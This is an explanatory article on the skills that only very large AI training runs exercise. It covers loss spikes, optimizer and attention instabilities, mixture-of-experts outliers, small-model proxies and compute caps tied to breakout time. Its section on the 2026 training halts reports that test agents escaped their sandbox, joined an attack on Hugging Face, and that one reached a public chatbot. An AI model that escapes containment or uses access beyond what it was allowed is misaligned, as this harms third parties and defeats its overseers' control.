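# Frontier training skills that only very large training runs exercise

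## What a frontier training run involves and what a halt would leave unpractised

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the largest AI models of its day. It uses tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI work, such as GPUs and TPUs) for weeks or months, and only a few companies have completed one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. The run was the company's largest up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

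Engineers everywhere practise most of the skills a frontier training run requires by working on small models every day. Only very large runs exercise the rest: working out why training has suddenly gone wrong, keeping the job running when chips break, finding hardware that silently computes wrong answers, and dividing one model among a building full of machines. If a treaty or anything else stopped large runs, nobody would be practising these skills. How fast they would fade matters to anyone designing a limit on AI development, since forbidden models are out of reach partly because they are hard to make.

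### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training repeats one short cycle, perhaps a million times.

The cycle starts with a batch, a set of text sequences that may hold tens of millions of tokens. In the forward pass the chips run the batch through the model and obtain, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss condenses these probabilities into one number:

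L = −(1/B) Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Here B is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, while one that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

The backward pass then works from the loss back through every layer to compute the gradient, which gives how much, and in which direction, a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss. Finally, the optimizer updates the parameters. In its simplest form, it subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the learning rate. Labs use more complex optimizers for large models. The widely used Adam family keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the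 second to scale down the steps of parameters whose gradients are large or erratic. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state, used to restart it) has to contain these averages along with the parameters.

All this happens on many chips at once. In the basic arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, so each group computes a different gradient. The groups average their gradients before updating their copies, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange is called a collective operation. Every group must take part, so they all wait for the slowest one, and a single stalled chip can hold up 100,000 others. Because a large model does not fit on one chip, the chips within a group must also pass intermediate results to one another many times in each step.

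### The phases of a run

Most frontier models go through three phases of training, though labs draw the boundaries differently. Pretraining uses most of the text, trillions of tokens, and the model learns by predicting each next token. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a narrower selection of text, with more code, mathematics and carefully chosen documents, often longer ones, usually while the learning rate comes down.

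In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the update makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Each step begins with the model generating text, sometimes a great deal of it, so a large share of the chips run the model to produce training data for the rest. Many of the tasks also require the model to run code or use software tools. This puts a capable but unfinished model in contact with other computers, which is why the training halts of 2026 centred on this phase.

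### What grows with scale

A rule of thumb connects the quantities. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations: each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the way forward, and in about twice that work on the way back. (N counts only the parameters that a token actually passes through.) If K chips each sustain s operations a second, the run lasts

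T = 6ND / (K × s)

Some round, invented figures illustrate the scale. A model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days. With 30 million tokens to a batch, that is a million steps of 4.5 seconds each. A proxy run, which is a small run that engineers use to predict how a large one will behave, might train a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. On 64 of the same chips, it takes 78 minutes. The large run uses as much computation as 1.5 million of these proxy runs.

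Three kinds of scale cause different problems in a training run: the number of chips, the size of the model and the length of the run. Adding chips adds parts that can break and increases the number of chips that take part in each exchange of data. A larger model behaves differently numerically, so settings that train a small model smoothly may not suit it, and engineers have to split it across more machines. In a longer run, rare events are more likely to occur, slow drifts have more time to build up, and the lab uses up more good text that it cannot replace. Engineers can sometimes increase one of these quantities without the others, for instance by training a small model for a very long time or by testing a huge cluster's network for an hour with a dummy model.

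Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, fitted a line to 38 frontier language models and found that training time had risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also expects a limit on the length of runs, because a developer with a fixed finish date faces a trade-off. Starting earlier adds computing time in proportion to the length of the run, T, but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computation is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold. Together that is about 4-fold a year, so g is 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On trend, frontier runs would reach that length around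 May 2027, though the interval for the date spans four years. After that, computation would grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster, and the number of chips is what a small run can least imitate.

Cost adds a further difficulty. The hypothetical run above uses 125 million chip-hours, which comes to $250 million at an assumed two dollars each. When a 78-minute run goes wrong, the engineer can change a setting and start again. A $250 million run is too expensive to restart that readily, so people must adjust it as it goes. They have to judge whether a rise in the loss will pass by itself, whether to return to yesterday's checkpoint and lose a day's work, and whether to change the data halfway through. They have no second run to compare against and few chances to find out whether they were right.

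### A test for frontier-only skills

A skill counts as a frontier skill if the problems it deals with do not appear in small runs or are too expensive to reproduce in them.

Engineers can practise finding a mistake in the code that computes the loss without a large run, because the mistake is there even on a single chip. Only a very large run gives them practice at clearing network congestion while 100,000 chips exchange gradients, since a faithful rehearsal needs close to that many chips. Many other skills are harder to classify. An engineer can learn the recovery procedure for a breakdown by switching off machines in a small cluster, but it is much less clear that this teaches anyone to cope when several things break at once and the cause of each is unknown.

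The set of skills that a halt would leave unpractised can also change. When a researcher finds a way to provoke a large-run problem in a small model, people can practise handling it without a large run. A very strict limit on training leaves more skills unpractised, because it also bans the medium-sized runs that would have served as practice.

### Compute caps and breakout time

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used in a training run. Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time a party abandoning a limit would need to reach the forbidden capability. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

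A proposal published in September 2026 applies the same design to a pause in frontier AI development. It bases the limit on breakout time and criticises caps on computation, or on the chips one organisation may hold, as a poor way to define it. Regulators would permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can carry out its own further development without people or AI that can enable attacks with biological weapons. The long interval is a safety margin, because AI breakout is hard to predict. Each better model speeds up work on its successor, whereas each pound of enriched uranium takes the same work as the last. The proposal's reasoning is that aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one and getting four months.

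Limiting chips then becomes a way to adjust the breakout time. A weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger model with half as many. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause could lower the permitted level and even order the destruction of the newest models.

The proposal's breakout time assumes a skilled team, so it holds constant the skill that a long halt might change. The formula for T gives only a minimum. The hypothetical run takes 52 days on 100,000 chips, or 520 days on 10,000, if nothing goes wrong. A team that loses a third of its time to faults and restarts needs 78 days instead of 52, and a team whose run collapses for reasons it cannot identify may need several attempts. If the ability to manage large jobs decays during a pause, the real breakout time is longer than the calculated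 time.

Counting on that would be rash. An inspector can count chips, but nobody can measure how well a group of engineers could run them, and a government planning to break out could keep its engineers in practice on work that the rules allow. How much practice the rules allow depends on what they limit. Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations per run, the example's 100,000 chips could still lawfully train one model together for about seven hours. That would exercise the network and the start-up procedures but teach engineers very little about the fifth week of a run. A limit of 10,000 chips per organisation would rule out even that short run. Fading skill would also slow developers who resumed lawfully, though it is disputed whether they would soon recover.

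Interest in such limits has spread to the AI companies. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

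### The halts of 2026

By then OpenAI had already paused some large training runs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued so that the company could study how its models behaved and check its safeguards. Customer-facing work also continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which describes the pause as OpenAI's first in any part of AI development over safety concerns.

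The hold on the large run ended ten days after that announcement. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that it had restarted the run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The hold lasted less than six weeks, even counting from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the attack. It is unclear how far the run had got before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" in August and "restarted" in September.

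OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after an agent under test found a way to send queries to a public chatbot on 20 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. Reuters dated the incident to 2 September and reported that reinforcement learning on frontier models resumed on 1 October (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Reuters described the restart in general terms, so it is uncertain whether the run that OpenAI had held back in August resumed that day. Nolan reported that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer.

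These stops are not evidence for or against the idea that skills fade during a halt. A halt could begin to show decay only if it lasted long enough for people to leave, forget, or lose touch with the systems they once ran, and neither company stopped for nearly that long. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and covered only certain frontier training. The company then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while keeping its largest run on hold. It had also stopped frontier-model jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, but it soon began clearing these to resume one at a time. Its engineers also did what OpenAI described as "substantial engineering work" to isolate and monitor its research clusters, which is close to the work of running them. Nobody measured how well the teams performed before and after, and if the restarted run did go badly, the new security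 controls would be as likely a cause as lack of practice.

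## Why the loss spikes or diverges in large runs

In a healthy run the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with some noise from batch to batch. A loss spike is a sudden jump above that curve. Most spikes end within a few steps, but some disrupt the model for hundreds. In the worst case the loss never comes back down, which engineers call divergence.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes training six open models, gives a precise definition of a spike:

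z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is the median loss over a recent window covering 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps. The team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 154 spikes in the training that led to the finished model and another 222 in stretches of training that the team threw away.

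### Why bad data is not the whole explanation

The best-known early case is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google trained in 2022. *COPUS* (2026) counts roughly 20 spikes in PaLM's loss. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped some of the data that followed, and the spike did not return. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of skipped batches at 200 to 500.

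In PaLM's training run, a batch caused a loss spike only when the model was in a particular state. When the engineers later trained on the same batches from a different point in the run, the loss didn't spike, so bad data alone doesn't explain the spikes.

*K2-Horizon* also suggests that certain batches are not enough on their own to produce a spike. Two of its models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller one spiked 509 times and the larger one 105 times, but the counts should have been much closer if the batches alone were responsible. The models' learning rates and shapes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. It does show that the bigger model is not always the less stable one.

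### How an update can raise the loss

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point only, so a step that is too long can overshoot. Take a model with a single parameter x and the loss ½cx², where c is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. The gradient is cx, and with learning rate η the update is

x → x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x

Each step moves x closer to the minimum at zero if ηc is below 2, but if ηc is above 2, x lands on the other side of zero, farther away than it started. At ηc = 2.2, the distance grows by 20% and the loss by 44% with every step.

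In a real model the curvature varies from place to place, so a spike can end by itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model trained at a learning rate η of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle at a point where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/η = 2.11. Whether spikes in large runs work this way is an open question, according to the same paper. Engineers have only a few partial explanations, and in each one something grows inside the model until an ordinary batch can set off a spike.

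### Output logits that drift

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. If y_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(y_i) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(y_j)

and the loss at that position is log Z minus the logit of the correct token. Adding 50 to every logit raises both terms by 50 and leaves the loss unchanged. Nothing in the loss therefore keeps the logits near any particular level, and over a long run they can drift.

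Drift is harmful because computers round the numbers they store. Many runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Rounding can therefore shift a logit in the higher range by 0.25, which changes exp(y_i) by up to 28%, and errors of that size carry over into the gradient. In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues reproduced output logit divergence in small models, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

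The standard remedy for output drift is a penalty called the z-loss, which adds λ(log Z)² to the loss. With λ = 0.0001, a log Z of 10 adds only 0.01, which has little effect. A log Z of 100 adds 1, which is comparable to the whole loss of a good language model, so training quickly pushes the logits back. A log Z that moves steadily away from zero is the warning sign. Output drift is the easiest of the known causes to deal with, because engineers can add the penalty before the run begins and it needs little attention afterward.

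### Attention logits that grow

The model's attention layers, where each token draws information from earlier ones, compute a second set of logits. Each layer computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each earlier token. The logit for each pair is q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The layer then turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel with different parameters.

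Queries and keys come from separate weight matrices, so doubling both matrices quadruples the attention scores. Once one score is far above the rest, the head puts nearly all its attention weight on a single token, and a small parameter change can move that weight to another token. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) calls this pattern a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest score climbs steadily, often almost linearly, until attention is too concentrated and the gradients spike.

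One remedy, query-key normalisation, rescales every query and key to a fixed length before comparing them. If the average squared entry is 1, each vector has length √d and no score can exceed √d, which is 11.3 for d = 128. (Many versions let the model learn an extra scale factor, which loosens the limit.)

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a different method, QK-Clip, for its Kimi K2 model. It trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an optimizer that makes each weight matrix's update about equally strong in all of the matrix's directions. Muon learns quickly, but it turns even a weak, persistent push on the attention weights into a full-sized update every time, so the attention scores can grow fast. After each update, if the largest score S in a head exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query weights and key weights each by √(τ/S). Kimi K2's threshold was 100, according to *MUON-RT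 Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). If a head's largest score reached 400, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights, which would bring the score back to 100.

*Motif 3* (2026), which describes a 314-billion-parameter model, reports that the equal split slowly destroyed the keys in early experiments. In this design five query heads share one key head, and repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them. The team therefore shrank the queries more than the keys, multiplying the keys by γ^r and the queries by γ^(1−r), where r = 1/(1 + √G) and G is the number of query heads per key head. For G = 5, r is 0.31, so in the example above the keys would shrink to 65% of their size and the queries to 38%. The team also had to modify the attention program to return the maximum score, S, because fast attention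 programs never store the full table of scores.

A high attention score can be harmless. *MUON-RT* measured scores of about 4,800 in a finished 7-billion-parameter model and found that they stayed within 1% of that level during further training. Growth during the run matters more than the level, and Kimi K2's threshold would have clipped more than two dozen heads in that model that needed no clipping. Clipping also doesn't prevent every instability. In *Musec* (2026), small models with clipped attention weights still oscillated or failed to converge at high learning rates.

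### Adam's running averages

The optimizer can cause a spike too. Adam's two running averages, here m for the gradient g and v for its square, determine the update u:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

u = m / (√v + ε)

The parameter then moves by −ηu. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients fade from the two averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

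Dividing by √v is meant to keep u near or below 1 whatever the size of the gradients, but v takes time to adjust. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and suddenly jumps to 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, u jumps to 3.3. With β₂ = 0.95, v adapts faster and u reaches only 0.5. *COPUS* attributes some of its spikes to this lag, saying they appeared when the batch size went up because the learning rate rose with it while v still reflected the old gradients. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which trained a chemistry model, stopped its spikes by lowering β₂ and moving the normalisation step inside each layer. A much lower learning rate also stopped them but left the model with a higher final loss.

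Molybog and colleagues at Meta proposed a subtler mechanism. They studied models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters directly, because a spike in a small model may have a different cause. The largest model's loss spiked often, the 65-billion-parameter model had moderate trouble, and the two smallest had none.

1. Early layers learn useful features, and their gradients shrink until they are far below ε, which was 10⁻⁸ in these runs.
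2. Updates there almost stop. If m and √v are both 10⁻¹⁰, then u is only 0.01.
3. As the layer is barely changing, and a very large batch averages away most of the noise, it gets nearly the same gradient at every step. The ratio m/√v drifts towards plus or minus 1 for every parameter. Nobody notices, since ε is still holding the updates down.
4. Later layers keep changing, until some batch demands a revision of the early features and produces a gradient larger than ε.
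5. The brake is now gone. If m and √v are both 10⁻⁷, u is 0.91. Every parameter in the layer takes a step of about the same size at once, in a direction that has little to do with the way downhill.
6. The next gradients are larger still, and the loss shoots up. Then the gradients start to vary widely, the parameters stop moving together, and training usually recovers.

This explains the odd result from PaLM. Skipping a batch removes the trigger, and the same batch does no harm once the averages have returned to normal. The measurements also fit this explanation, since updates clustered around two values in some layers of the larger models but never in the two models without spikes. Four runs are still limited evidence, and the largest also had 32 times the batch size of the smallest and more than three times as many layers.

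Molybog and colleagues blamed Adam because every large run up to then had used it or a close relative, and they called for a test with another optimizer. DeepSeek later used Muon for most of the parameters of DeepSeek-V4 and still had serious spikes, so Adam cannot be the only cause. This was only a partial test, since DeepSeek kept a version of Adam for the first and last layers, and Adam may still be one of several causes. For those layers, DeepSeek set ε to 10⁻²⁰, a trillion times smaller than in Meta's runs. Molybog and colleagues had suggested lowering ε, but DeepSeek does not explain its choice.

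### Outliers in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts (MoE). An MoE layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have a great many parameters while using a small share of them on any one token. Inside each expert there is usually a unit called SwiGLU, which passes its input x through two branches and multiplies the results:

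output = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) × W_up x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to near zero. If both branches produce 10, their product is 100, but if both produce 100, it is 10,000. An expert whose branches learn to produce large values in the same places can therefore output enormous values even with ordinary-sized weights.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun's report on a 196-billion-parameter model, traces how one expert's output can become huge. Some pairs of tokens are so common that a single expert comes to specialise in one pair. The model adds up the outputs of all its layers and rescales the sum to a standard size before predicting the next token. If one expert's output is huge, it dominates the sum and the prediction becomes almost certain. For a very common pair, that certainty lowers the loss, so training keeps enlarging the output. The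 Muon optimiser speeds up this growth because it keeps making full-sized updates in the same direction.

The loss doesn't show any of this until the numbers overflow or something downstream breaks. When StepFun let the problem develop in a comparison run, the loss curve looked the same as in the runs with a remedy. The problem was visible in the ratio of the largest to the median expert output in each layer, which rose sharply in the last layers but stayed normal in the middle ones.

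### The case of DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges" in training DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each MoE layer has 384 experts, plus one that every token passes through. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so the run took at least 350,000 steps.

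Going back to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers found that the spikes consistently came with outliers in the MoE layers and that routing seemed to make the outliers worse. They do not explain how, but an outlier could plausibly distort the next router's input and send tokens to the wrong experts. Those experts would then train on unfamiliar tokens and produce new outliers.

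To break this cycle, the engineers introduced anticipatory routing. At step t, the model computes with its current parameters θ_t but chooses experts using older parameters, θ_(t−Δt). An update that disturbs the network therefore can't change the routing until Δt steps later. Keeping two copies of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in memory would take a great deal of space, so the system loads each batch Δt steps early, runs it forward through the model at that point, and stores the choice of experts for step t.

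The extra forward pass makes training about 20% slower, even after the engineers overlapped much of it with other work, so they left anticipatory routing off by default. When the system detects a spike, it automatically rolls the run back a short way and turns anticipatory routing on, then returns to normal training after a while. If a run spent 5% of its steps in this mode, it would take about 1% longer.

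DeepSeek's other measure, SwiGLU clamping, limits the outliers directly. It restricts the linear branch to values between −10 and 10 and caps the gate branch at 10, so no product can exceed 100. DeepSeek used the clamp throughout training and reports no loss of performance.

DeepSeek says it does not have a full theory of why either measure works. It also doesn't report the number of spikes before and after, or a comparison run without the measures, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The engineers knew that the combination kept their model stable, which allowed them to finish training it.

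Other teams disagree about the clamp. *Motif 3* opposes it, arguing that extreme values can carry useful information and that a clamped value no longer receives a gradient to bring it back. The Motif team instead added a mild penalty on large outputs. Isolated outliers disappeared, but the growth spread over many more channels and the outputs kept growing overall. At StepFun, limiting the experts' weights only delayed the explosion, while limiting the values inside the experts, as DeepSeek does, stopped it.

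### Runs that went smoothly

*Step 3.5 Flash* reports only one brief loss spike in more than 17 trillion tokens of training on 4,096 chips, and credits its monitoring for this stability. The chips sent out nearly 6 million measurements per step. Collecting them inside the training loop would have taken several seconds and doubled the length of each step, so the engineers built a separate server to collect them in the background, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second.

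The monitoring helped to find three faults. In early experiments, the loss sometimes shot up and never recovered, but restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the problem. Bad data or a bad setting would normally have caused the same failure again, so the engineers suspected the arithmetic. Simulations showed that one part of the Muon calculation could, in rare cases, accumulate rounding errors into an extreme value when done in bfloat16. The engineers switched only that part to float16, which has a smaller range but higher precision, and those spikes did not come back. The second fault was that some experts contributed almost nothing to the output even though the router still sent them a normal share of tokens. The third was the runaway expert output described above.

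*InfiX-V1* (2026) also traces most of the loss spikes in its 209-billion-parameter model to rounding and outliers. It reports that computing token positions in bfloat16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. The router was also sensitive to rounding, which can make two close scores equal and send a token to a different expert. The load-balancing system counts the tokens each expert receives, and bfloat16 cannot represent every whole number above 256. Moving these few calculations to 32-bit numbers added almost no overhead.

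Outliers appeared in the last three layers well into training. Since 99% of the values there were below 10, the engineers set a clamp at 16 to affect only the extremes. The loss rose briefly, then fell fast and ended up lower than without the clamp. The team never had to go back to a checkpoint or reduce the learning rate.

DeepSeek may have needed more than better monitoring. Its model was about eight times as large as either of these, and a team that reports few spikes may have avoided them through its design or by luck. The two runs show that ordinary bugs cause some spikes. Engineers could remove such a bug for good once they found it, but the symptoms alone did not distinguish it from a deeper instability. A faulty chip can also corrupt the numbers, so engineers have to rule that out too.

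### What engineers decide during the run

The easiest response to a spike is to wait. Half the spikes that remained in the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest model lasted four steps or fewer, and most of those in Meta's 546-billion-parameter run passed within about a dozen steps. But waiting can waste time. In one case from *K2-Horizon*, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and was still too high more than 400 steps later. The team then went back about 2,500 steps and trained through the same stretch without trouble. The theory of Molybog and colleagues does not predict which spikes will recover.

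Engineers who restart from an earlier checkpoint have to choose how far back to go. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and normally restarted from the latest one. While training its largest model, the team went further back 40 times, and the longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or 141 billion tokens of training. On the hypothetical $250 million run in the previous section, that many steps would take over five hours and cost about $1 million.

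Restarting too close to a spike can waste more training time than going back further. Near step 199,555, the loss of the same model jumped from 0.9 to 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place, and further restarts mostly ended the same way. A rollback to step 196,000 got past it. A few hundred steps later new spikes appeared, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before someone moved it back another 500 steps, to step 200,000, which worked. The engineers could not have predicted from the loss curve how far back to go.

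Skipping data, as the PaLM engineers did, works well mainly early in a run. Molybog and colleagues found that spikes became more frequent later, as more layers reached the fragile state, until there was too much data to skip. Skipping also loses data, though not necessarily for good. When training its 300-billion-parameter model, the Ling team cancelled any update that caused a spike and mixed the data back into later batches at random (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025).

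Lowering the learning rate makes every step shorter and nearly always helps. Meta's engineers lowered it for OPT, an earlier model, before restarting the run after an instability. A lower rate also slows learning for the rest of the run, so it is a poor fix for a problem that might have passed in ten steps. Some teams accept more spikes in exchange for a high learning rate. K2-Horizon's rate stayed at its peak through nearly all of pretraining, and spikes continued until late in the run. The one model in the family with a steadily falling rate had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The team suspects that the constant rate explains the difference, but the model with the falling rate was also by far the smallest.

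The last option is to change the model while it is training, as the InfiX engineers did with their clamp. The Motif team went further. When the router in an early layer collapsed and sent most tokens to a few experts, the engineers overwrote it with a working router from a neighbouring layer. They did this several times before the collapses stopped. This is a strange fix, since each router had learned to choose among its own layer's experts. To try it on an expensive run, an engineer would need a good sense of how much disturbance a network can tolerate.

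### How much of this is automatic

Software now handles most of the first response to a loss spike. On K2-Horizon's largest run, a program checked the loss every half hour. If it found ten consecutive steps with losses above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. A looser test alerted the engineers without restarting the run. Ling's training system cancelled bad updates automatically, and DeepSeek's switches to a different way of training until the danger has passed. In 2022, skipping batches usually required a person to watch the loss.

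These programs are narrow, however. K2-Horizon's thresholds are fixed numbers that suit one stretch of one run. When the team changed the data mixture halfway through, the ordinary loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, so every normal step would have met the first condition, and someone would have had to choose new thresholds. The program also monitors only the loss, so it would have missed StepFun's runaway experts.

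No one has shown that software can reliably predict a spike in a run of this size. The K2-Horizon team tested whether the overall size of the gradient could predict one. It did so only in the last ten steps before a spike, when a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds, and by then the spike may already have begun. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) found earlier warnings in the logs of small models, and measurements from inside the model look more promising than the gradient. Someone still has to decide which measurements to collect, and the most useful ones so far came from engineers who had already seen the failure. For example, Motif's alarm for an underused expert goes off when the least-used expert in a layer gets less than 30% of the median number of tokens.

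DeepSeek's system is the most automated of these. Its detector can apply anticipatory routing without help, but only because people had first noticed that rollbacks were failing, connected the spikes to outliers and routing, and invented a remedy that nobody fully understands. K2-Horizon's designers deliberately let their program keep restarting from the same checkpoint, because repeated failures at one step are a sign that an engineer needs to decide how far to go back.

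## Which instabilities can be reproduced in small models

DeepSeek's engineers traced their spikes to outliers in the experts in a training run that few organisations could afford. Researchers can provoke some other instabilities for much less money, usually by training a small model under conditions that nobody would choose for a real run, such as a learning rate that is far too high, very low-precision arithmetic or corrupted data.

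### Raising the learning rate

In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman, Liu and colleagues trained small language models at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At the high rates, the models developed both logit problems known from large runs, growing attention logits and drifting output logits. Output logits drifted even in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. Query-key normalisation and the z-loss, which engineers had used to fix these problems in large models, also worked in the small ones.

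Without query-key normalisation, the learning rate at which training failed was lower for larger models. A rate that is safe for a small model can therefore break a large one, and raising the rate in a small model partly imitates an increase in size. To compare models, the researchers defined learning-rate sensitivity:

S = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at peak learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the lowest final loss across all rates. Taking the minimum keeps a diverged run from counting as worse than an untrained model. Suppose ℓ₀ is 10.4 and ℓ* is 3.0. If five of the seven runs reach 3.0 and two diverge, S is 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1. If all seven end within 0.1 of ℓ*, S is at most 0.1.

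Sensitivity rose with model size even in models with query-key normalisation, and it rose faster with added layers than with added width. A longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its peak, reduced sensitivity.

Wortsman and colleagues also used small models to predict a failure in a larger one. They recorded the largest attention logit 2,000 steps into each run and found that every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to these logits across model sizes and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value. This was a single prediction of a failure whose warning sign they already knew.

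### Carrying settings to a larger model

Labs also use small runs to choose the settings for large ones, because testing several learning rates at full size would be too expensive. *K2-Horizon* reports that the best learning rate in its small models fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters used per token. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, trained at a peak rate of 0.0008. For the largest, which uses 23 billion parameters per token, the rule gives 0.00016, and the rate used was 0.00014.

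Another method, µParam, adjusts each layer's learning rate to its width so that the best overall rate stays the same as the model gets wider. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, it kept the best rate steady but did not reduce sensitivity to the learning rate or remove the need for query-key normalisation at high rates.

Settings for large runs can be based on little evidence. The K2-Horizon team halved the planned batch size of its 375-billion-parameter model after comparing two batch sizes in three narrow models. The smaller batch lowered the training loss by 3% to 5%, but the gain on held-out text was at most 1.1%, and one of the three models did slightly worse.

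Well-chosen settings also don't guarantee a stable run. Four K2-Horizon models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters followed nearly the same loss curve once the team rescaled the losses. Three of them needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9. The largest model in the family needed 13.8 in its first phase. Small runs apparently predict the general course of the loss much better than they predict the spikes.

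### Failures that arrive late

Some training runs look healthy for most of their length and then fail permanently. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) call these failures "time-bomb spikes" in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. They studied them in models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using high learning rates and far more training tokens than models of that size normally get. Two 404-million-parameter models had almost identical losses for most of their 96 billion training tokens, and then the one with the higher learning rate began to get steadily worse.

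The instability starts in the output layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At every step the gradients of these vectors add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the target probabilities each add up to 1. A plain gradient step therefore leaves the average vector unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so its updates need not add up to zero. Suppose three tokens have gradients of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and each is of typical size for its token. Adam turns them into 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. Over many steps the average vector drifts, and all the logits drift with it.

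This shared drift can do harm only through rounding. To see how much rounding mattered, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer:

- Runs that both stored and computed the layer in bfloat16 failed first.
- Runs that stored its weights in 32 bits but computed in bfloat16, the usual arrangement in large runs, failed later.
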